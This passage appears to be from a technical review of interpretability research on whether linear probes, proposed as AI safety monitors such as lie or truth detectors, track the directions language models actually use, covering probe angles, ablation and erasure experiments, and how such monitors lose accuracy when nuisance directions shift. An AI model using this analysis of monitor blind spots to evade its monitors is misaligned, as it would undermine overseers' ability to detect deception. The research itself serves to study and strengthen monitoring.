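where s is the signal, n is an unrelated nuisance such as the topic of the text, and a and b are unit vectors 5 degrees apart. The model's output is a · h, so the signal affects it with a gain of 1. To read s without interference, a probe has to ignore movement along b, so its direction u must be perpendicular to b. In the plane of a and b, that puts u 85 degrees from a. The probe's raw score is u · h = sin 5° × s, or 0.087s. Multiplying by 11.5 recovers s exactly.

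Ablating u leaves the output almost unchanged. It subtracts (u · h)(a · u) from the output, which is 0.087 × 0.087 × s, or 0.76% of the signal's effect. Swapping the component along u between two inputs shifts the output by only 0.76% of the difference between their signals. The probe nevertheless reads, without error, a variable that drives the model's behaviour. A researcher who found an angle of 85 degrees and no effect from either intervention could miss this and conclude that the probe had nothing to do with that behaviour. Haufe and colleagues' formula would reveal the connection, because the probe's pattern is exactly a.

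Because the pattern shows what varies with the score rather than what the model uses, it includes the effect of any surface cue in the data.

### When the nuisance changes direction

A probe that works by cancelling a nuisance depends on the nuisance keeping its direction. If b turns by 5 degrees, the nuisance contributes 0.087n to the raw score, and scaling by 11.5 turns that into n. The score is then s plus or minus n, so the nuisance enters with the same gain as the signal. In general,

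nuisance gain = sin(turn) / sin(original angle between a and b)

If the original angle were 30 degrees, a turn of 5 degrees would give a gain of only 0.17. As the nuisance direction gets closer to the signal direction, the cancelling probe gets closer to perpendicular to the signal, and a smaller turn of the nuisance is enough to ruin the probe's readings. A change of topic, writing style or prompt format could plausibly cause such a turn.

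To see how this would affect a monitor, let s be 1 for lies and −1 for honest answers, and let n be normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3. The table compares the AUROCs of three probes, all fitted with the nuisance direction 5 degrees from the signal direction.

| Probe | Angle from a | Nuisance at 5° (as in training) | Nuisance at 10° | Nuisance at 15° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 85° | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
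| Ridge, λ/n = 1 (here n is the number of examples) | 36° | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Difference of means | 0° | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Choosing between these probes by their angle from a would rule out the only one that works well on familiar traffic. That probe is about as good as the others after a turn of 5 degrees and clearly the worst after 10. Sim and Park found a similar pattern with unsafe prompts, where logistic regression lost its average lead over class means on benchmarks left out of training.

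The angle is therefore better evidence about a probe's robustness than about its relevance. A large angle is a reason to test the probe on data where the likely nuisances vary, and to include such data in training. If the nuisance varies along several directions in the training data, the probe can no longer do well by cancelling only one.

### Regularised and unregularised probes

Emneby and colleagues' study shows how much the fitting method alone can change a probe's direction. They compared probes with directions found by distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction by gradient descent until swapping the component along it between two inputs has the intended effect on the output. They used two models. The first is a toy transformer with activations of 64 numbers, which predicts the output of a random process with three hidden states. The probe's target is the set of three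 probabilities an ideal predictor would assign to those states. These probabilities add up to one, so the probe and DAS each yield a plane. The second model is Llama-2-7B with the birth-year task, where each method yields a single direction.

| Model | Method | Angle from DAS | Variance along the direction | Prediction error | Error after intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy transformer | Least squares | 89.8° | 0.00000001 | 0.00009 | 0.214 |
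| Toy transformer | Ridge | 28.9° | 5.1 | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Toy transformer | DAS | 0° | 9.7 | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 84.7° | 0.021 | 0.067 | 13.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge | 26.3° | 3.8 | 0.251 | 7.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0° | 8.3 | 0.689 | 6.4 |

In both models, the ridge probe is much closer to the DAS direction than the least-squares probe is. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine of a 26.3-degree angle is 57 standard deviations above the mean for random directions. This is good evidence that probes and the directions a model uses have some reason to align. As the ridge penalty grew in Llama-2-7B, the probe turned steadily towards the DAS direction, then away again once the penalty was too large.

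Emneby and colleagues fitted about a dozen ridge probes to the labels alone, then picked the penalty that gave the lowest error after intervention. An operator who picked the penalty by prediction error instead might not get the same alignment. They also fitted and evaluated the probes in the table on the same data, without a held-out split, which biases the prediction errors for Llama-2-7B in favour of least squares. The toy dataset contains every sequence of up to eight symbols, so its prediction errors describe the whole population.

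They also fitted probes on 80% of the data and tested them on the rest. In Llama-2-7B, the least-squares error rose from 0.05 on the training data to 0.38 on the held-out data, while the ridge error rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. The target has a variance of 1, so the least-squares probe still explained about 62% of the variation in birth years among people it had not seen, compared with 72% for ridge. Yet swaps along the least-squares direction had no measurable benefit. As in the two-direction example, a probe can carry a good deal of information about its target even when intervening along its direction has no effect.

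The DAS direction in Llama-2-7B works best for changing the model's answer, but a linear readout from it explains only 31% of the variation in birth years, even on the data used to fit it. The model presumably also uses birth-year information that this direction does not contain. If an operator replaced the ridge probe with the DAS direction, the monitor would be more closely tied to the computation that produces the answer but considerably worse at reading the year.

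The 89.8-degree angle in the toy transformer is weaker evidence than it seems, because Emneby and colleagues report the larger of the two principal angles between planes, and the other could still be small. A floor and a wall that meet at a right angle have a larger principal angle of 90 degrees, but their smaller one is zero because they share a line. The ridge probe's 28.9 degrees is more informative, because the smaller angle can't exceed it.

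The least-squares probe's direction is also a poor guide to which axes its readings depend on. In the toy model, 91.5% of the probe's squared weight lies on a single principal axis with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸. That axis accounts for less than a billionth of the variation in the score. Removing the weight on it would barely change the readings but could turn the probe by a large angle.

In Llama-2-7B, much of the least-squares probe's weight probably reflects sampling noise. Emneby and colleagues used half of the prompts to find the principal axes and the other half to measure how each axis varies with birth year. For 3,976 of the 4,096 axes, the covariance was within three standard errors of zero. They also used DAS to search combinations of the 100 axes with the most weight for a direction that changes the answer, and found none. This result doesn't distinguish noise from cancellation,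 because DAS would also find nothing along u in the two-direction example. The rise in error on unseen people is better evidence of noise, because a probe that cancelled a stable nuisance would keep its accuracy.

### Angles depend on the choice of coordinates

A cosine also requires an inner product, a rule for multiplying two vectors that defines lengths and angles. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, show that training does not by itself select one. A language model turns the text so far into a context vector and has another vector for each word it might produce next. The probability of a word depends only on the products of the context vector with the word vectors. Doubling the first coordinate of every word vector and halving the first coordinate of every context vector leaves every product, and so every prediction,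 unchanged, but it can change the angle between two directions. For example, if the differences between two pairs of words were (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular, they would become (2, 1) and (2, −1), which are 53 degrees apart.

Park and colleagues propose choosing an inner product under which concepts that can vary independently, such as English versus French and male versus female, are perpendicular. They estimate this inner product from the inverse of the covariance matrix of the word vectors. In LLaMA-2-7B, most pairs among 27 concepts were nearly perpendicular. Their theory also implies that, under such an inner product, the same direction both measures a concept and changes it. To test this, they calculated a steering direction for male versus female from pairs of words. When they added enough of it to the context vector for "Long live the", the most likely next word changed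 from "king" to "queen".

So whether reading and steering directions differ can depend on the inner product. But Park and colleagues studied only the vectors from which the model computes its word probabilities, and left the intermediate layers, which most monitors use, for later work. Their evidence for this particular inner product is also open to dispute, because *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, by Golechha and colleagues (2025), reports that the perpendicular structure appears practically everywhere, including places where it should not.

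Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, also point out that the cosine between a probe and a steering vector depends on the coordinates used for the activations. If an invertible matrix A changes the coordinates, so that an activation h becomes Ah, then a steering vector v must become Av so that adding it has the same effect. The probe's weights w must become (Aᵀ)⁻¹w to give the same scores. Software stores v and w as lists of numbers of equal length, but they change in different ways, so the cosine between them is guaranteed to stay the same only under rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling.

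In the two-direction example, one could describe each activation by the pair (s, n). The probe weights would then be (1, 0) and the output weights would be (1, 0.996). The angle between them would be 45 degrees instead of 85, although the probe's scores and the model's outputs would not change.

The freedom to choose coordinates depends on where in the model one measures. Attention heads compare vectors called queries and keys, and Yao and colleagues show that one can transform both without changing what the model computes. Angles among keys therefore reflect a choice of parameters rather than the function the model computes. This transformation leaves the residual stream unchanged. Many models also rescale each activation to a standard length before a layer reads it, which makes ordinary angles in the residual stream more meaningful. But these angles still don't account for how much the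 activations vary along each direction.

The correlation between the probe's score and the model's output measures how closely the two vary together, and it is the same in any coordinates. In the two-direction example, where s has a standard deviation of 1, the correlation is 0.32 when the nuisance has a standard deviation of 3 and 0.90 when the nuisance has a standard deviation of 0.5. The angle is 85 degrees in both cases.

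It also helps to know how far a monitor's score moves when the activation moves along the direction the model uses. The change in the score is w · v, which is the same in any coordinate system, and dividing it by the score's standard deviation expresses it in standard deviations. Emneby and colleagues do not report this figure for Llama-2-7B, but it follows from their angles and variances. A shift of one standard deviation along the DAS direction moves the ridge probe's score by 1.3 of its own standard deviations, and the least-squares probe's by 1.8. The least-squares probe, at 84.7 degrees, therefore responds to the direction the model uses at least as strongly as the ridge probe, at 26.3 degrees, though it may also respond to many other things.

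## The calendar experiment and the objections to it

An angle of about 88 degrees means little on its own, because chance would produce it too. Fadnavis and colleagues therefore combined the angle with ablations. Removing the subspace that their probe read hardly affected the model's answers to calendar questions, while removing another small subspace at the same layer destroyed its ability to answer them. They conclude that a probe can give high-confidence readings from a direction that the model has stopped using, with no outward sign of the change, and that this undermines proposals to use probes as safety monitors.

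### Reading dates and breaking answers

The main model, Gemma 2 2B, answers questions such as how many days there are between March 15th and June 22nd (the answer is 99). It gets 42% of them right.

The probe predicts the day of the year. Fadnavis and colleagues treat the year as a circle, so that December 31st is next to January 1st, and give day d the coordinates sin(2πd/365) and cos(2πd/365). March 15th (day 74) is at 73 degrees on the circle, and June 22nd (day 173) is at 171 degrees. The probe uses ridge regression to predict the two coordinates from the activation. They fitted it on 3,650 prompts, with ten wordings for each day of the year. Its R², the share of the variation in the target that it explains, reached 0.996 in layer 20 and was 0.981 in layer 1, where they made their interventions.

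To find a subspace that the model uses, Fadnavis and colleagues adapted distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues described in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2024). Emneby and colleagues ran this search with swaps between two inputs, but Fadnavis and colleagues used ablation. At each of 400 steps, they removed the activation's component in the current subspace for eight questions, measured the probability the model still gave to the correct answer, and rotated the subspace slightly to lower that probability. They used 232 questions for the search and kept 100 for testing.

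| Subspace removed at layer 1 | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Probe | 0.6 |
| Random, four dimensions (average of 25) | 0.04 |
| Search, two dimensions | 38 |
| Search, four dimensions | 42 |

Removing the four-dimensional subspace left no correct answers. The probe's 0.6 points amount to two answers in 332. When the search had two dimensions, the angle between the probe and the used subspace was 88.3 degrees, exactly the chance angle. When it had four, the angle was 87.9 degrees, compared with a chance angle of 87.6.

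Fadnavis and colleagues also calculate a damage ratio, which is the accuracy lost when they remove a subspace divided by the average loss for random subspaces with the same number of dimensions. For the four-dimensional used subspace, it is 42/0.04, or 1,050. This ratio is very unstable because its denominator is so close to zero. In another of their runs, removing random subspaces lowered accuracy by about 0.24 points, which would make the ratio 175, and their 95% interval for that ratio includes all values above 103 and all values below −129. The plain difference of 42 points, which they also report, is a better measure.

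### Larger models, other tasks and an untrained network

The search found a damaging four-dimensional subspace in all four models they tried.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after removing the used subspace | Points lost to random subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 44% | 0% | 0.20 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 42% | 0% | 0.04 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51% | 0% | 0.00 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 51% | 6% | 0.00 |

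For the two larger models, the paper contains neither an angle nor the effect of ablating a probe, so these results replicate the damage from the search but not the contrast with the probe. The loss from the search shows no clear trend with scale, at 44, 42, 51 and 45 points. Fadnavis and colleagues say that the dissociation sharpens with scale because the damage ratio exceeds 450,000 in both larger models, but the ratio is that high only because random subspaces caused no measurable damage there.

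They repeated the protocol in Gemma 2 2B on single-digit addition and on movement along a number line. Removing the used subspace reduced accuracy from 100% to 32% on addition and from 20% to 0% on the number line. Removing the probe's subspace did not change accuracy on addition and raised it by 6 percentage points on the number line. The angles between the two subspaces were 88.1 and 88.4 degrees. The probes had an R² of 1.0, but the addition task had only 25 prompts. A linear probe with 2,304 inputs can usually fit any labels on 25 examples, so a perfect R² is weak evidence unless it was measured on held-out examples.

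A probe could also read dates from Pythia 1.4B before training, with an R² of 0.956, compared with 0.998 afterward. An untrained network gives each token its own random vector, so a regression can learn which vectors go with March even though the network has learned nothing about the calendar. Like Alain and Bengio's results on untrained networks, this shows that a high R² is weak evidence that a model has learned what the probe reads. The result does not show whether a trained model uses the dates.

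Fadnavis and colleagues' most interesting evidence about the computation comes from attention heads. For each head, they took the average activation for every day of the year, calculated how strongly the head would attend from each day to each other day, and averaged the scores of all pairs the same number of days apart. In Gemma 2 2B, 24 of the 208 heads had a pronounced peak. The peaks clustered at 30 and 61 days in either direction, roughly one and two months, with none at seven days. The same offsets appeared in Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Removing the ten leading heads together lowered Gemma's accuracy by 17.2 points.

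A model that counts days by stepping through months would plausibly have such heads, but the scan is not very selective. It flagged 133 heads in the untrained Pythia model and only 62 after training. A second method, which estimates each head's effect on the answer, produced a ranking of Gemma's heads that was almost uncorrelated with the scan's (0.035), though half of the 24 flagged heads were among the second method's top 48, about twice as many as expected by chance. The flagged heads also write only 1.17 times as much into the used subspace as other heads do, so the month offsets are weak evidence about what that subspace carries.

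### The case against monitors

Fadnavis and colleagues argue that their date probe's result would hold for almost any probe, because in a space of thousands of dimensions, two subspaces of a few dimensions each are almost always nearly perpendicular. They fitted probes for the day of the year, the month, the season, the quarter, the day of the week, and whether a date falls before or after the solstice, and they built a seventh subspace from gradients of the loss on the correct answer. All seven were within 2.8 degrees of the angle expected by chance. They also constructed an example by hand in which the contents of the subspace the model uses changed greatly while the probe's reading stayed nearly correct.

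They conclude that better probe design cannot remove this blind spot, and cite as evidence a "deception monitor" that they trained on the same activations, which was 88.4 degrees from the used subspace. According to the supplement, this probe predicts whether the model's loss on a calendar question will be above or below the median, so it is a confidence monitor, not a deception monitor. Its AUROC was 0.76, so a probe at about the angle expected by chance from the used subspace could still predict the model's performance better than chance.

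Another of their tests used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. They found no mutual information between the probe's predicted date and the squared length of the activation's component in the used subspace, and inferred that the probe carries no information about the state of the mechanism. However, squared length discards most of the information a subspace can hold. Suppose the used subspace stored the date as a point on a circle centered at zero. The squared length would be the same for every date, so its mutual information with the probe's prediction would be zero, even though the point's position gave the date exactly.

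Removing the used subspace did move the probe's reading somewhat, by 16.7 days on average, compared with 5.9 days for removing random subspaces. The difference may only reflect how much more of the activation the used subspace contains, but an operator watching the probe would still have seen the reading change.

Fadnavis and colleagues also propose an error signal that measures how much of a date token's activation lies outside a 12-dimensional subspace typical of dates. On 979 questions about clinical texts, this score detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.627. The entropy of the ten most likely tokens, which requires no access to activations, did better, at 0.671. They describe their score as derived from the used subspace, but their pseudocode computes it from the axes along which the average activations for different dates vary most. This comparison therefore does not test whether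 reading the used subspace would make a better monitor.

The word "abandoned" also goes beyond the evidence. It implies that the model once computed with the probe's direction and then stopped, but none of the experiments tracks such a change.

### Dates are not durations

The probe predicts a date, but Fadnavis and colleagues say the model computes a duration in the used subspace. Days 74 and 173 are 99 days apart, and so are days 1 and 100, so a direction that encoded duration would give the same reading for both pairs, unlike one that encoded a date. Even a model that used both quantities might well keep them in perpendicular directions.

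Testing this objection would require a probe for the duration itself, which Fadnavis and colleagues did not fit. In their comparison of seven probes, every target except the gradient subspace is a property of a single date. In a separate comparison of targets, they tried the day of the year with an extra harmonic and a compressed code for the month, which are also properties of a single date. The gradient subspace, which depends on the model's answer, came closest to the used subspace, at 84.8 degrees in this comparison. There is a structural reason for a probe for the model's output to align with the directions that determine that output, so a duration probe could well have come even closer.

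The distinction also affects how to interpret the probe's ablation. A correct answer depends on both dates, so a model that gets 42% of the questions right presumably obtains the dates from somewhere. Fadnavis and colleagues include this step in their own account, describing layers 18 and 19 as extracting calendar position and layers 20 to 25 as converting it into a duration. If the model uses the dates, and removing the probe's subspace does no harm, the ablation probably left the dates available in another form or place.

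One such place is the date tokens themselves. In the supplement, Fadnavis and colleagues say that the search's ablation alters the activation at "the pre-token position", apparently the last position before the answer. If they ablated the probe's subspace only there, the activations at "March 15th" and "June 22nd" would have kept all their date information, and later heads could have read it from them. The heads whose removal does the most damage are in layers 11 and 12, well after layer 1. In that case, ablating the dates at the last position would have little effect even if the probe had found exactly the directions in which the model stores them.

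### A search for damage

Fadnavis and colleagues optimised the probe's subspace to predict dates and the other subspace to worsen the model's answers.

The paper describes the search inconsistently. In the main text and the pseudocode, the search minimises the loss on the correct answer with the subspace removed, which would find the subspace whose removal helps the model most. Elsewhere in the supplement, it maximises that loss. The reported final values, such as −105.3, show that the search maximised the loss, and so found the subspace whose removal does the most damage. The loss is the negative log of a probability and can't be below zero, so these values must have their sign reversed.

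The contrast in accuracy is therefore partly built in, because the experiment compares a four-dimensional subspace at layer 1 that was selected for harming accuracy with one that was not. The result still shows that removing four of 2,304 dimensions can be enough to ruin the answers, but a subspace can have that effect without encoding the duration.

Several of their own results suggest that it carries something else. After the ablation, the model's answers no longer began with a number. The average loss rose by about 69, so the probability of the correct answer fell by a factor of about 10³⁰. Guessing uniformly among the roughly 256,000 tokens in Gemma's vocabulary would give a loss of only 12.5. A model that lacked only the duration would presumably still answer with a number, and would sometimes be right.

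The subspace also seems to encode grammar more than arithmetic. Fadnavis and colleagues compared it with the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to split activations into many simpler components. At layer 1, the features closest to the used subspace respond to forms of the verb "to be". Within a question, the share of the activation that lay in the subspace was highest just after the name of a month and at the final "is", and lowest at "between". The subspace may therefore carry a cue about what kind of answer should come next. However, they also report that its directions resemble the embeddings of month names, which better fits a role in the calendar computation.

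Removing the subspace did not stop the model from producing numbers in general. Accuracy stayed at 100% on 80 addition questions and 80 counting questions, though it fell from 37.5% to 27.5% on questions about how many items remain after some are taken away. The search also gave similar subspaces from different starting points, and searches on two halves of the questions gave subspaces less than 15 degrees apart. This shows the result is reproducible, but a weak point in the model would be reproducible too. On differently worded questions about dates, accuracy fell only by about half, from 17.5% to 8.5%.

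The amount removed also differs. On the prompts used to fit the probe, the part of the activation in the used subspace had on average 19% of the activation's length, compared with 4% for random four-dimensional subspaces and 3% for the probe. Random subspaces are therefore a weak control for the search, since removing them disturbs the activation much less. But size can't by itself explain the collapse, because removing the 50 autoencoder features most related to dates took out 58% of the length and caused a drop of only 11.5 points.

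Removing the four directions along which the activations vary most lowered the model's accuracy by 18.5 points, nearly half. These directions were 86.7 degrees from the used subspace, about one degree from the chance angle. If the angle alone determined the effect, removing them would have been as harmless as removing the probe.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates a related problem. An intervention on a subspace can change the output as if it had changed a feature, when it has actually worked through a normally dormant pathway. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 or −1, depending on the date, and has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output but is always 0. Ablating the direction (1, 1)/√2 turns (1, 0) into (0.5, −0.5) and (−1, 0) into (−0.5, 0.5). The second number now varies with the date, so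 the output does too, although the model used neither number before the intervention.

Makelov and colleagues studied patching, in which researchers replace the component along a direction with its value from another input. The example shows that ablation can create the same illusion. A search that maximises damage does not exclude such directions. Fadnavis and colleagues found that removing the four directions one at a time raised the loss by between 0.08 and 0.51, while removing all four raised it by 68.8. They interpret this as cooperation among the directions, but one would also expect it if the joint ablation pushed the activation into a state that never occurs in normal use.

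Searching with swaps would be a stricter test, because a subspace that makes the model give the duration belonging to a different question is much harder to find than one that makes it fail. Emneby and colleagues searched this way for birth years, with the probe and the search aimed at closely related quantities, and their ridge probe largely agreed with the result. Their experiment differs from the calendar experiment in too many ways to show which difference matters.

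### What is left after ablation

Even if the subspaces were compared fairly, the probe's 0.6 points would still be a problem, because removing the direction a probe reads may not remove the information. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) tests this by fitting a new probe after the ablation.

In Jiang's example, a model stores a yes-or-no quantity y twice, as the activation (y, y), and the probe happens to read the first copy. Removing the first coordinate leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can still read y perfectly. The model's accuracy collapses if it uses the first copy and doesn't change if it uses the second, so neither result shows whether the model needs y.

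The experiments use four-layer networks with 128-dimensional activations, including transformers and several recurrent designs such as Mamba. The networks are trained on three tasks. In parity, the network must output whether a string of bits has contained an odd number of ones so far. In S3, it must output the combined effect of a sequence of rearrangements of three objects, and in Dyck-2, how deeply nested the current position is in a sequence of brackets. In each task, the probe predicts the quantity that the model has to output, so unlike the date probe, it has the right target.

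After Jiang removed one direction, refitted probes scored within 0.02 of their original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs. On Parity, a probe on Mamba's last layer scored 0.987 before the ablation and 0.988 after refitting. On Dyck-2, a probe on the transformer's first layer scored 1.000 both times.

Jiang then applied iterative nullspace projection, which Boxo and colleagues used to count deception directions, until the probe performed at chance or 100 directions had been removed. Unlike Boxo's group, Jiang also deleted the resulting subspace while the model ran. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Amnesic Probing* (2021), arguing that researchers should judge a property's importance by what a model does without it, not by how well a probe reads it. Jiang added a comparison with random subspaces of the same size and reported what a new probe could still read.

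The loss is relative to what the model could lose:

relative loss = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance)

On Parity, where chance accuracy is 50%, a fall from 100% to 52% is a relative loss of 0.96. The table shows some of the averages over four training runs.

| Task and model | Directions removed | Relative loss | Loss from random subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, transformer, last layer | 96 | 0.945 | 0.001 |
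| Parity, Mamba, last layer | 72 | 0.464 | 0.000 |
| S3, transformer, last layer | 96 | 0.968 | 0.039 |
| S3, Mamba-2, last layer | 77 | 0.981 | 0.021 |
| Dyck-2, transformer, first layer | 32 | 0.829 | 0.038 |
| Dyck-2, Mamba, third layer | 32 | 0.564 | 0.032 |

In nine of the ten model-task combinations for Parity and S3, repeated erasure reduced relative accuracy by 0.78 to 0.98, while erasing random subspaces reduced it by at most 0.04. In the main comparison, removing a single direction on these tasks had reduced it by no more than 4.9%, although an appendix gives 19% and 32% for two of the Parity models. Jiang concludes that the models rely on representations that appeared inert under single-direction ablation.

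For Parity and S3, this conclusion is less striking than it looks. In eight of the ten combinations, the erasure was at the last layer, and the probe's target was the model's own output. Only a normalisation step and a linear output layer come after that. If no linear probe can read the answer from the last layer, the output layer usually can't either, so a large loss is almost guaranteed, though not strictly, because normalisation is not linear. In one Mamba run, after Jiang removed 23 directions, a new probe was at chance but the model still solved the task.

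The Dyck-2 result for the transformer is better evidence that a model relies on what a probe reads, because three more layers follow the one Jiang altered. However, the erasure was incomplete. Even after Jiang erased 100 directions, a new probe scored 0.314, where chance is 0.09, and by that point erasing random subspaces also lowered the model's performance by 0.586.

The evidence from pretrained models is even weaker. Jiang fine-tuned Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M and removed up to 256 directions from their 768-dimensional activations. On Parity, the relative losses were 0.71 for Pythia and 0.89 for Mamba, against 0.024 and 0.013 for random subspaces, but the results varied a lot between training runs. Only 4 of 16 runs across the two tasks reached chance before the 256-direction limit, so most of the erasures were partial. On Dyck-2, removing random subspaces of the same size already caused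 a relative loss of 0.418 in Pythia. Even these pretrained models are small, and the erasure covers only what a linear probe can read.

Erasing parity took 96 directions, but that number depends partly on how the probe is fitted, as does Boxo and colleagues' count of deception directions. So it doesn't mean that the model holds 96 copies of parity.

### Whether erasure rescues the calendar result

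Jiang's objection relies only on the refitting result, so it holds even if repeated erasure is an imperfect test. It applies directly to the calendar probe. Fadnavis and colleagues do not report refitting a date probe after the ablation, so the 0.6-point loss doesn't show that the model can answer without the dates.

A variance check supports the same conclusion. Jiang ignores single-direction ablations unless the probe's direction carries at least three times as much variance as a random one, because removing less than that hardly changes the activation. Pretrained Mamba on Parity failed this check. Removing its probe direction reduced performance by 0.02%, although repeated erasure reduced it by 0.89. The date probe would probably fail too. Length and variance are different measures, but its subspace contains only 3% of the activation's length, compared with 4% for random subspaces, which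 is far below the threefold threshold.

Fadnavis and colleagues anticipate part of the objection. They used three methods to erase the date, each removing four dimensions, and found that the angle between each erased subspace and the subspace the model uses was also close to what would be expected by chance. They infer that erasing what a probe finds leaves what the model uses in place.

| Erasure method | Angle from the used subspace | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
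|---|---|---|
| Iterative nullspace projection | 88.1° | 0.0 |
| LEACE | 86.8° | −1.0 |
| Mean projection | 87.3° | 18.5 |

LEACE makes the smallest change that prevents a target from being predicted linearly, and mean projection removes the differences between class averages. Jiang's objection concerns whether the date is still readable after the erasure, which the angles don't show. The angles also don't predict how much an erasure lowers accuracy. Mean projection erased a subspace that was further from the used subspace than LEACE's was, and within about a degree of the chance angle. Yet it lowered accuracy by 18.5 points, nearly half of the model's total, while LEACE didn't lower it at all.

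The two results near zero are more relevant, but removing four dimensions by nullspace projection would probably leave the date readable. Jiang needed dozens of directions for most of the small networks, and 256 were usually not enough in activations of 768 numbers, whereas Gemma's activations have 2,304.

LEACE is more efficient, so its result is the best evidence for Fadnavis and colleagues' view. It can make a date's coordinates on the yearly circle linearly unreadable by removing a few dimensions. But the model might use the month as a category, and the differences among twelve monthly averages can span eleven dimensions. Removing four would then leave much of the information about the month, as well as the day of the month.

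The choice of layer adds to the doubt. Fadnavis and colleagues chose layer 1 based on how well a probe reads the date there, but by their own estimate, layer 24 affects the answer most and layer 1 is near the bottom. Jiang found that in every pretrained model tested, the layer where a probe read best was not the one where removing the probe's direction did the most damage. Fadnavis and colleagues measured the angle for probes at all 26 layers, but always against the subspace from layer 1, so they did not test whether a probe in a later layer lines up with what the model uses there.

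The ablation does support the narrower claim that Gemma can answer as well as before without the directions this probe reads at layer 1. To test whether it can answer without the dates, researchers would have to erase them at the date tokens as well as at the last position, confirm with a refitted probe that they were gone, and compare the damage with that from erasing random subspaces containing as much of the activation. They would have to fit a probe to the duration to find out whether a probe can locate where Gemma computes the answer.

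## Interventions on truth, caution and confidence directions

The calendar experiment used a probe for dates, which no operator needs to monitor. Safety monitors would instead detect things such as whether a statement is true, whether the model lacks the evidence to answer, or whether it is about to give in to a user who is wrong. Researchers have intervened on directions for all of these, with more varied results. Removing the whole direction of a truth probe changed 18% of a model's answers, whereas removing the date probe's subspace lowered accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points. Intervening on some other directions had no measurable effect, or an effect that did not match the direction's label.

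### Which parts of a truth probe affect the answer

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, split a truth probe into parts using a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long dictionary. Its encoder turns the activation into thousands of numbers f₁, f₂ and so on, most of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each number by a fixed direction and adds up the results:

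h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + constant

Training makes the reconstruction accurate while keeping most of the numbers at zero. Researchers call the dictionary entries features and hope that each one corresponds to something recognisable. The autoencoder for layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B has 16,384 features.

The same sum splits a probe's score into contributions from the features:

w · h ≈ f₁(w · d₁) + f₂(w · d₂) + … + constant

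Each feature's contribution to the probe's score is its alignment with the probe (w · d) multiplied by its activation (f). A feature with alignment 0.8 and activation 0.1 adds 0.08, while one with alignment 0.1 and activation 4 adds 0.4.

The probe uses the method Bürger and colleagues devised in 2024 to separate truth from negation. Tiwari and colleagues gave the model factual statements, told it to respond incorrectly, and recorded its activation just before it answered "True" or "False". The probe distinguished true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

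They then ranked the features by the size of each feature's alignment with the probe, and separately by the gradient, which measures how much the model's preference for "True" over "False" changes when the feature's activity changes slightly. Only a small minority of the top features appeared in both rankings, though far more than expected by chance. The rankings shared 12 of their top 100 features (0.61 expected) and 22 of their top 200 (2.44 expected).

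Removing 16 of the shared features changed the model's answer on 13% of statements, and removing 54 changed it on 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6% of answers, and removing random features changed 1%. The effect of removing shared features peaked at 31% with 96 removed and fell to 10% with all 126 removed, because the lowest-ranked ones pushed the answer in the opposite direction.

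The gap was narrower when Tiwari and colleagues chose the features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half. The shared features then changed 12.2% of answers (about 98 of 800), and the probe-only features changed 8.5% (about 68). Random features still changed only 1%, so the probe-only features clearly affect the model's answers.

The model had been instructed to respond incorrectly, and removing the shared features mostly changed right answers to wrong ones rather than making it more honest. In one set of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and four changed the other way, while the share of correct answers fell from 40.3% to 33.0%. This means that about 74 of the 90 changes replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The shared features apparently favour the answer "True", so removing them makes "False" more likely regardless of the facts.

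Tiwari and colleagues treat this consistent shift towards "False" as a sign that the features are causal. But the model had answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements, so most answers could only change to "False". Removing the features changed 86 of the "True" answers (12%) and 4 of the "False" ones (4%), so the imbalance is much smaller in rates than in counts.

A comparison of sets of 16 features shows more clearly what the probe has to do with the answer.

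| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| Shared by both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Largest gradient | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Tiwari and colleagues found the set in the first row by searching for a few features that together reproduce the probe's score. The search used no information about the model's answers, yet it found the features whose removal changed the most answers. Removing them changed almost as many answers as removing the whole probe direction, which changed 18.1%. So in this model, the features that supply most of the probe's score also affect the answer. Tiwari and colleagues accept that the failure is specific to judging features by their alignment alone, a narrower conclusion than their title suggests.

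They also argue that the 16 shared features localise the causal effect of the probe's direction, because removing them changes two-thirds as many answers as removing the whole direction. This is doubtful, because removing the shared features shifts the probe's score by only about 5% (last column). Each feature also has a component that the probe does not read, and these components probably account for most of the effect on the answers.

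Logistic regression probes would have been harder to analyse in this way, because the features they rely on depend on the penalty used in fitting. Tiwari and colleagues fitted such probes with different penalties, and training accuracy never fell below 0.98. But of the 30 features with the largest weights in the unpenalised probe, only about four were still in the top 30 under the strongest penalty.

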